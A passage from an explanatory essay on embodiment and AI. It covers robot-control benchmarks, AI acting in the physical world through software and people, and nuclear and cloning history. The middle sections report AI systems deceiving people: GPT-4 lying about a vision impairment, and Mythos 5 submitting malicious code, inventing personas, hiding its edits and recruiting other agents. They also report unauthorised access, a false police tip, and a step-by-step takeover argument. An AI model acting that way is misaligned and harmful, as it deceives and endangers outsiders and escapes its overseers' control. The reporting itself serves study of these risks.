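| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 27% | 100% |

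Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 40%, compared with 95% for the people. Claude Opus 4.1 turned left and right to get a better look at a bag until it became disoriented. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and went back to its charger six seconds later.

Training for robots did not eliminate these mistakes, even though they look like the kind a mind without a body would make. Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini that Google had trained further to reason about the physical world, scored 27%. It may have started from a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The individual percentages are also rough, with three people and five attempts per task. All six models are now old.

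In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader set of tests for Anthropic. They found that the amount of help a language model got with the robot's body mattered as much as the choice of model. With no help, the models mostly failed. No model got a simulated humanoid with 29 joints to stand up from the floor. Controlling legs in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models managed fewer than one every two seconds, so the researchers had to pause the simulation while the models worked. A robot arm doesn't need to balance, but when the models chose each of its movements themselves, the best one completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove.

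Small aids improved the models' performance a lot. On ten of the kitchen tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a cursor over the camera image and look up what was there and how far away it was. In navigation tests, a compass reading helped more than any extra view. The models could work out what to do with a plate, but had trouble locating objects and telling which way the robot was facing.

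Berman and colleagues also let the models supervise a VLA, accepting or changing each movement it proposed. The models all did far better than they had alone, but worse than the VLA did without supervision, because they kept overruling good movements. On three new tasks that the VLA could not do, the best models made partial progress by correcting it, and Mythos Preview completed a fair share. General knowledge seems to help most on tasks outside the robot's training.

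No model completed one lap of an office corridor when controlling a real robot dog. Grok 4.1 Fast, looking for a table, saw its reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it.

By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was outperforming most models built specially for robots on a benchmark called RoboDojo Sim, according to 易 (2026) in *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu. Claude succeeded 64.9% of the time on the benchmark's 42 simulated tasks, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded 29.8% of the time. GPT-6 Astra is one of the strongest models in mathematics, so skill at reasoning does not automatically bring skill with robots. Claude has also used real robots to unscrew bottle caps and draw pictures, in some cases without training for the task.

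In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola compares a language model in charge of a robot to a puppeteer. He thinks such models could soon be quite competent with robots in general, and that they could then use any internet-connected robot as a tool after a software update. They are still slower than purpose-built systems and perform far worse.

Google DeepMind still builds specialised models and announced a new one, Gemini Robotics 2.5, the same week. 易 reports that the model raised the success rate for picking up pastries with tongs from 5% to 100%, and for untying a bow from 0% to 70%. Humanoid robots using it sorted car parts at Mercedes plants in Germany and Hungary with 96% success. Google hasn't said how many attempts the 96% figure covers or how often people had to step in.

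### AI that writes the robot's software

A language model that is too slow to move a robot's leg in real time can still write a program that does it. Anthropic tested this kind of work with a robot dog. In the first experiment, *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees who knew little about robotics split into two teams, one with Claude and one without, and tried to program the dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude took about half as long as the other team. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the job alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

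Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did nearly all of it alone. In the second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), it had a laptop plugged into the robot dog, and a researcher only approved its commands and told it when to go on. Both human teams had finished four of the same tasks, such as reading the dog's camera and writing a program to steer it. The four tasks took the team without Claude 361 minutes, the team with Claude 181, and Opus 4.7 under 10. Anthropic had made no special effort to train it for robotics.

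Most of these tasks were programming, which language models were already good at. In the actual fetching, Opus 4.7 got the dog behind the ball but could not knock it back in a controlled way. The human teams' programs also failed at this, though people could nudge the ball back using a hand controller after some practice. An employee with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, so the teams were a fairly weak standard for comparison.

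Other researchers have agents write the robot's control program while the robot is working, using ready-made functions for finding an object or closing a gripper. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports that one such system, CaP-Agent0, had only basic functions to build on and equalled or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks.

Ken Goldberg's research group also has agents build the simulation they practice in. Lorica describes how a model used a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar to build a simulation of the scene, which agents then used to improve the robot's program. In one trial the real robot knocked the bar over, because nobody can reliably tell from a video how heavy a bar is. A person, or a robot with a force sensor, could find out by pushing it.

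Ambi Robotics, which makes warehouse robots, had agents spend about ten hours studying 500 events from its machines' daily work and proposing three improvements. The company tried all three in customers' warehouses for ten days. Two slowed the robots down, and the third sped them up by 4.2 packages an hour. Failed proposals like the first two do little harm when a trial on real machines can catch them.

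### A body without general intelligence

Waymo took the opposite approach with its driverless taxis, building a system for one physical task and giving it an enormous amount of practice. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, *Fortune* reported in November. The figure is Waymo's own, but the cars clearly work, since they give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

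That same month California barred them from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country. A learner driver who had never seen a closed freeway would probably still stop for the police, because she knows what police are for.

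Waymo's cars have sensors, a physical body and constant feedback from the world, but are still nowhere near generally intelligent. So a body is not enough, as Fellous and colleagues accept. The cars also partly support LeCun's remark that teenagers can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Machines can now drive more safely than people, at least on Waymo's roads, but they needed vastly more practice.

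### Which claim about bodies survives

None of this evidence supports the claim that intelligence without a body is logically impossible. Brooks's argument was about engineering, and software in a simulated world could meet the requirement that Fellous and colleagues propose.

The evidence so far is against the practical claim that robots are the quickest route to artificial intelligence, at least for cognitive work. Software proved famous theorems before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen, whereas Brooks expected reasoning to be fairly simple for a machine that could already move around. Software now mainly helps robots, rather than the other way round. Google, for example, uses its general model Gemini 4 Argon to create simulated practice for robots and to work out from video why they failed.

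The claim that a system needs a body to *acquire* intelligence is strongest for physical skill. VLAs learn from recordings of real robots, and a video doesn't show how heavy a metal bar is. But the body doesn't have to be the system's own, since one robot's recordings can train a model for another. Google DeepMind (2026) says that its smallest robot model can adapt to a new body with a few hours of data. Fable 5.2's results suggest that a general model can also learn a good deal of physical skill, although outsiders don't know how much robot data it trained on.

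Brooks and Moravec were right that moving about in the world is hard, and the remaining difficulty is largely reliability. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot that gets 99% of its 10,000 daily movements right still makes 100 mistakes a day. They quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. Definitions of general intelligence that include physical work require just as much reliability. If Barnett's model Ferrari took 100 steps to build, a robot that got each step right 96% of the time and never corrected a mistake would finish about one car in 60.

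## How software without a body affects the physical world

Software can change the physical world without a robot by sending commands to machines on a network, spending money, and persuading or paying people to do things for it. The danger a disembodied system poses depends on both its intelligence and how well it can use these channels. Chalmers's pure thinker couldn't harm anyone, however intelligent it was, because it has no outputs.

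### Machines, advice and money

Software already controls many machines. In 2018 Google let an AI system from DeepMind control the cooling in several of its data centres, and reported that this cut the energy used for cooling by about 30%. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, largely by going to substations and working the switches by hand. Both attacks show how much harm code can do once it is inside the systems that control equipment, but people planned them over many months, so they don't show that an AI system could get the code into those systems.

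Software can affect the physical world through people who act on its advice. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet. He then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months and was hospitalized with bromide poisoning. His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him.

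In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and people filled the fridge. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. One day Claude told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, although it had no body.

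Newer models made fewer such mistakes, and in April 2026 Andon Labs reported a more ambitious experiment. The company leased a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. People will evidently work for a software manager when a company is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, as Andon Labs does here. Luna could not have signed the lease or the employment contracts itself.

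An agent may also hide that it is software. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a test in which the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model relied on a researcher to operate the browser.

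### The July 2026 test

Three years later, an agent tried to deceive strangers with no researcher at the keyboard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running agents on simulated computer networks, where they had to solve security challenges such as finding protected data. The agents had internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs affected real people and organisations.

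In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Mythos 5 also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

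AISI thinks the agents were simply trying to complete a hard task. In some runs, faulty instructions made a legitimate solution look impossible, but some agents went outside the test even when they had all the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them not to deceive real people. These conditions differ much from ordinary use, and one evaluation can't show how often agents would do this elsewhere.

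During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much this mattered by replaying the attack in a simulation for AISI, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked separately, that an attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. Yet it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

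Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. None of the other six did so in more than 8%. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 almost never did, but they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour, so their restraint may not carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have concluded that there was nobody to harm.

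When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was usually a practical obstacle, such as failing to pass the checks that keep bots from opening accounts. These checks limit what software can do alone, but one cooperative or gullible person can get it past them.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, a few days before the AISI incident, a much smaller model sent false information to a real police website. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police, and Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them in October.

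If the tip had reached the police, a detective might have spent days on it or called the victim's family. Claude would not have needed to be persuasive, because the police take tips seriously and have people to follow them up.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In each case, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. To find out how common serious incidents are, Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as severe. Only about 9 million of those records showed signs of internet access, so the larger figure makes such cases look rarer than they are. An earlier, narrower search had also missed one of the four cases.

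### Laboratory work through other people

A chatbot cannot handle laboratory equipment, so its help in a laboratory depends on how well a person carries out its instructions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet, then had them attempt the same tasks in a real laboratory, such as growing cells. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

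The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a tenfold improvement very unlikely, but a smaller, useful improvement is still possible. The trial also tested models that are now well over a year old. Its participants were beginners, and someone with laboratory training would have less trouble carrying out good advice.

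Software can affect the physical world through experts who make and test the proteins it designs in a laboratory. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five different targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to the news site UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*.

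Nobody could tell which 11% of the designs would bind without making and testing them, but at that success rate the testing need not take long. If each design independently has an 11% chance, a laboratory that tests 20 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds (1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90). Binding is only an early step towards a useful drug, and the later steps take far more human work.

### The argument that software could defeat humanity

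Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could overpower humanity without starting out with bodies. He thinks they would not even need to be much more intelligent than people, because there could be so many of them. He sets aside the question of why they would want to. In outline, his argument is this:

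1. Once a developer has trained a human-level system, it has enough computing power to run a huge number of copies.
2. The copies could get money and resources, by honest work or by fraud and hacking.
3. They could recruit people by paying, deceiving or threatening them.
4. With that help, they could set up computers and robots somewhere safe from human interference.
5. From there they could build up enough strength to win a conflict.

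The first step depends on how much more computing it takes to train a model than to run it. If training takes *C* operations and one copy needs *r* operations per second, the training computers could run *N* copies for a year, where:

N = C / (r × 3.2 × 10⁷)

The last number is the number of seconds in a year. With 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ per second for each copy, *N* is about 300 million, in line with Karnofsky's "several hundred million". Both inputs are guesses about a future system. The claim that many copies can run at once is well supported, since companies already do this with today's models. But the copies would start out on machines whose owners can switch them off.

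There is partial evidence for the next two steps. Mythos 5 tried hacking and deception without being instructed to do either, but one careful maintainer stopped its attack. Luna hired staff, but it had Andon Labs' money and legal standing. Recruiting people to do something harmful is harder than finding shop assistants, though the recruits don't have to know what they are doing. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and both said they had thought it was a prank for a video. Their recruiters had met them in person, which software cannot do.

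Nothing so far supports the fourth step. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and is hard to hide, and language models in charge of robots still struggle with kitchen tasks. The last step is a prediction about a war that has no precedent, and it assumes that the copies would work together against people. Mythos 5's offers to other agents show that some cooperation can arise unplanned, but those agents were all trying to solve the same puzzle.

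### Dependence on people for power, chips and repairs

One reply is that AI systems would not survive wiping out humanity. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025), lists four things a system would need to do it: the aim of doing so, control of important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

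Today's systems clearly lack the last of these. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, most of them caused by faulty hardware. Software handled nearly all of these automatically, for example by restarting the work on other machines, but that works only while there are spare machines, and people have to replace the broken parts. Making new chips takes even more people. A single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers around the world. Power stations also need fuel and people to run them.

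The strong evidence that AI systems depend on people is a good reason to doubt that a system without capable robots could get rid of people and carry on for long, but a much weaker reason to expect that it would do no serious harm. Ransomware gangs attack hospitals and power grids despite relying on them like everyone else. A catastrophe could kill millions of people and still leave enough engineers to keep the data centres running, or it could be over before the hardware wore out. Dependence would also restrain a system only if it cared about its own survival and foresaw the consequences of its actions. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 continued its task even when it could say, if asked, that this would harm a real person. A system that works like that might destroy something it depends on.

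People have some control over a system that depends on them for power and parts, because they can withhold both. But they would have to know that something was wrong and agree to act, and a company may be reluctant to shut down a system that earns it money. A system that planned ahead would have a reason to cooperate until robots could do the repairs, so its good behaviour before then would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

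## What followed the first atomic bomb and the first cloned mammal

People can withhold power and chips from an AI system only if enough of them agree to, and agreeing may be harder once somebody has shown what such a system can do. Earlier technologies give some idea of how often people hold back after such a demonstration. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned an adult sheep, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone since.

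### How the Soviet Union got the bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its scientists benefited from published physics, from spies, and from knowing that a bomb had worked.

Anyone who read the journals could learn the basic physics. German chemists discovered in late 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and researchers in several countries soon saw that this might make a bomb possible. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian describes how two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, worked from a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, on critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. By 1941 the two had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms. Peierls and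 Otto Frisch had used the same paper to tell the British government that a bomb would take kilograms of uranium, not tons.

According to an article in The New York Review of Books, a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics, and correctly inferred that the United States had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge that the Soviet Union start its own.

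By then a Soviet agent had already sent Moscow a British report that judged a bomb feasible. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap, and German troops were advancing on Moscow, so nobody acted on the report for about a year. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, later passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, along with properties of plutonium that Soviet scientists could not measure because they had no samples. Khariton and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, had orders to hurry, so they copied the American design. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that an engineer at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, also passed on information about the design. Holloway believes espionage saved the Soviet programme months or even years, according to the Carnegie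 Corporation of New York (1995).

The Soviet bomb project stayed small until Hiroshima. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Stalin had known about the American project for years, but only proof that the weapon worked led him to make his own a priority.

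Uranium was the main bottleneck for the Soviet bomb. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, secretly controlled 97% of the world's known supply. But uranium turned out to be reasonably plentiful. Hardly anyone had looked for it before the war because it had few uses. In 1946 the Soviet Union found large deposits in its zone of Germany. The shortage still helped delay the bomb, which Kurchatov had originally promised for 1947.

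Most American forecasters expected the Soviet Union to take longer than it did to build an atomic bomb. Groves, who had more access to secret information than anyone, told the Senate in November 1945 that it would probably need 15 to 20 years. Physicists with less access tended to guess about five years. The CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and repeated that estimate in a report issued five days before the first Soviet test. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles but underestimated what Stalin could force a ruined country to give up. The physicists' guesses were better partly because they gave those obstacles less weight.

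After the first atomic bomb, a Soviet one was very likely with Stalin in power. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Soviet scientists could have gone ahead without the spies, though more slowly. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had hoped that telling Stalin about the bomb before its use would lead to international control. Holloway shared that hope when he began his history but had given it up by the end, because he thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway. Scientific ability was not enough by itself, however. Chemists in Germany had discovered fission, but Germany decided during the war not to make a full-scale attempt at a bomb.

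### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test helped bring about a far more dangerous weapon. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, and designers can make the explosion almost as large as they like. In October 1949 a committee under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, advised the US government against rushing to build one. President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead, largely for fear that the Soviet Union would build one first. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. It was nearly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

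Truman's fear was well founded. Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb goes back to 1945, when the physicist Yakov Frenkel sent Kurchatov a memo about the idea, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, and in 1955 it tested a full hydrogen bomb. Britain followed in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. China went from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in 32 months, whereas the United States had taken more than seven years. Gordin notes, however, that no country has built an atomic bomb faster than the three and a half years the Americans took.

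The new weapon also surprised its designers. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the 1954 Castle Bravo test, which they expected to release as much energy as 6 million tons of TNT. It released as much as 15 million tons, because a form of lithium they had assumed would do nothing added fuel to the explosion. More than a thousand people were seriously exposed to fallout, and the number of deaths is still disputed.

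But this escalation stopped. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb equivalent to about 50 million tons of TNT, and nobody has tested a larger one. Larger bombs remained possible, but armed forces had no use for them, because they wanted smaller warheads as missiles became more accurate.

### Why nine countries have the bomb and not twenty-five

In March 1963, when only four countries had tested a nuclear bomb, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces this figure to a secret study by Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, who estimated how soon various countries could test a bomb and how much they wanted one. The table shows some of these estimates alongside what happened.

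| Country | Years to a first test (1963 estimate) | Motivation (1963 estimate) | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Never built one |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Has weapons but has never confirmed it |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Gave up its programme |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built one |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested a device in 1974 |
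| Italy | 5–6 | Low | Never built one |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Gave up its attempt |

McNamara thought that eight of these countries could test a bomb within six years. More than sixty years later, only three of the eight have nuclear weapons. The nuclear states are now the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Pakistan and North Korea do not appear in McNamara's table. Neither does South Africa, which built six bombs and dismantled them after ending its programme in 1989.

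The low number doesn't prove Kennedy wrong, because he was giving a warning and governments acted on it. American intelligence agencies were already less alarmed. Three months later, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) correctly concluded that the weapons would not spread widely in the next ten years.

Few countries have built the bomb, but those that did made many. The world's stockpile peaked at around 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and is still about 12,000. Once a country had developed its first weapon, making more was much easier, and rivals could not easily prevent it.

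Lack of knowledge did little to limit the number of nuclear states. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no access to classified information to design a bomb, and by 1967 they had a design that experts judged credible. Getting the material is harder. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb needs, so a country has to build either a plant to separate it or a reactor to make plutonium. These facilities are expensive and hard to hide, and the countries that make the equipment can refuse to sell it. Advanced chips may be a comparable bottleneck for AI. The technology has still spread. Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

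Alliances reduced the need for a bomb and the freedom to build one. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and the United States could threaten to withdraw it. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea into dropping its plans for a bomb, and in 1988 it made Taiwan close a research reactor after a Taiwanese scientist who was spying for the CIA defected.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, added inspections. It recognises five nuclear states, which promise to negotiate about disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and in return get access to civilian nuclear technology. Almost every country belongs. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

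Scholars disagree about which of these mattered most. Lavoy credits American policy, arguing that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons became a top priority under President Johnson and that American efforts slowed it considerably. The historian Francis Gavin also considers American pressure central, including treaties, sanctions and threats of force. The political scientists Jacques Hymans and Etel Solingen focus on the governments that might have built a bomb. Hymans thinks that few leaders ever truly wanted one, and Solingen argues that governments that depend on foreign trade and investment have strong reasons to avoid it. In a 1985 assessment that Lavoy summarises, American intelligence came closer to Hymans's view, concluding that the incentives to build a bomb had never been as strong as analysts once thought.

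The treaty's effect is especially hard to measure, because a country that doesn't want a bomb gives up little by signing. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence that pressure works, since both had started working towards a bomb before they stopped, but both also depended on the United States for their defence. Pakistan was much harder to stop. Its future leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said in 1965 that his people would eat grass if necessary to match an Indian bomb. Outside pressure seems to have worked well on reluctant or dependent countries and badly on determined ones.

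Analysts meanwhile became more fatalistic. Lavoy notes that a 1982 intelligence estimate treated the further spread of nuclear weapons as a matter of "when rather than if". Since then, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa has given up its own.

### Cloned sheep and monkeys, but no cloned people

Dolly the sheep was born in July 1996 at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh. Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues had taken cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe, fused each with an egg whose chromosomes they had removed, and placed the resulting embryos in other ewes. The 277 fused eggs produced 29 embryos and one lamb. Other scientists had cloned sheep from embryo cells in the 1980s, but Dolly was the first mammal cloned from an adult.

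Other laboratories then cloned mice and cattle by 1998, and pigs, cats, horses and dogs by 2005. Monkeys took until 2018, when a team in Shanghai announced two healthy macaques. The researchers had placed 79 embryos made from foetal cells in 21 surrogate mothers. They also placed 181 embryos made from adult cells in 42 surrogates. Two babies were born from these, but both soon died.

Scientists have also taken the first steps toward cloning humans. In 2013 a team in Oregon cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells but did not try to start a pregnancy. The only well-known claims of cloned babies came without evidence. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned baby in December 2002 but never allowed an independent test.

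The technical risk is an obvious deterrent to human cloning. The monkey experiments used 260 embryos and 63 surrogates to produce two surviving babies. A doctor with the same success rate would have to ask dozens of women to go through pregnancies that would nearly all fail, and might then deliver a sick child.

Many countries have also made human reproductive cloning illegal. Britain banned it in 2001, and anyone who places a cloned embryo in a woman there faces up to ten years in prison. In 2005, the United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration. The United States has never passed a federal law against it, although some states have, and the Food and Drug Administration maintains that any attempt would need its permission. Law can't be the whole explanation, since there have always been places where a rich and determined person could try.

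Professional norms cover some of the gaps. Wilmut himself opposed cloning people. A scientist who tried it would need eggs, surrogates, a clinic and skilled colleagues, and would probably lose the respect of most other scientists.

There is also little demand for human cloning. A cloned child would be a much younger identical twin, with its own life and character, and couples who cannot conceive usually have other options, such as IVF or donated eggs and sperm. The same technique became a business in animals, where customers wanted it and the law allowed it. Companies clone pet dogs for about $50,000, and in 2016 the Argentine polo player Adolfo Cambiaso rode six clones of one mare in a championship final.

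It is hard to tell how well laws and norms alone would prevent human cloning, because danger and lack of interest have always discouraged it too. If cloning became as safe as IVF and a million people wanted it, the existing rules would be tested in a way they never have been.

Gene editing gave a related norm a harder test. In 2015, scientists at an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to make babies from edited embryos until the method was safe and society broadly approved. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had needed only a small team and a fairly cheap tool. The norm did not stop him, but it shaped the response. Scientists around the world condemned the work, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China made it a crime to implant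 edited or cloned embryos in a woman. A third child was born from the same project, but nobody else announced such a birth for at least the next six years. The norm is now under new strain because American start-ups began raising money in 2025 for research on editing embryos.

### Arguments that inventions are inevitable

Some people think such restraint only delays a technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the "technological completion conjecture" in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Under this conjecture, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, so long as scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease". A society might ignore a technology for centuries, but if research in general continues, tools and knowledge improve until even a tiny effort is enough to develop it.

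Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of work, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even while other research continues. He also says that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it.

Human cloning shows how little the conjecture rules out. As work on monkeys improves, the ability to clone a person is getting closer, as Bostrom would expect, but there may never be a cloned person. The conjecture has no deadline, so a hundred years without a human clone would not refute it. It is even less informative about whether other developers will replicate a capability. Once one country had the bomb, humanity had obtained that capability, and the conjecture would have held whether the number of nuclear states stayed at one or rose to fifty. It bears more on successors,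 since a more powerful system would be a new capability, but it still allows any amount of delay.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton supported a similar idea with historical evidence. He pointed to thousands of cases in which scientists had independently made the same discovery. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 in 1922. Merton concluded that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers focus on the problem. He noted that this idea was itself a multiple discovery, since people had kept coming up with it for centuries.

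In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that seem to have had only one discoverer. For example, other scientists later made many of the discoveries that the eighteenth-century chemist Henry Cavendish had left unpublished. On this view, a genius speeds up science but is not indispensable.

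The stronger claim is hard to test because, when a discovery has only one known discoverer, a supporter can always reply that someone else would have made it later. Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's also leave out whatever nobody has found. The more modest claim fits the early history of the bomb well, since Soviet and British physicists made similar calculations from the same paper. But Merton's condition about attention matters as much as the one about knowledge, and governments and professions can influence what researchers focus on. A bomb also requires factories, which have to be built deliberately.

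Recent writers have stretched the idea much further. The AI company Mechanize claims that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever choices people make now. The Cosmos Institute quotes this claim and rejects it, and Merton's evidence doesn't support it. When two people find the same thing within a few years, the second did not need the first, but both might have failed if their governments had refused to fund the work or had imprisoned them for trying.

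### The calculation with many hands

Another argument relies on the number of people who might try. If *n* actors each have a chance *p* of succeeding in any given year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds within *t* years is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

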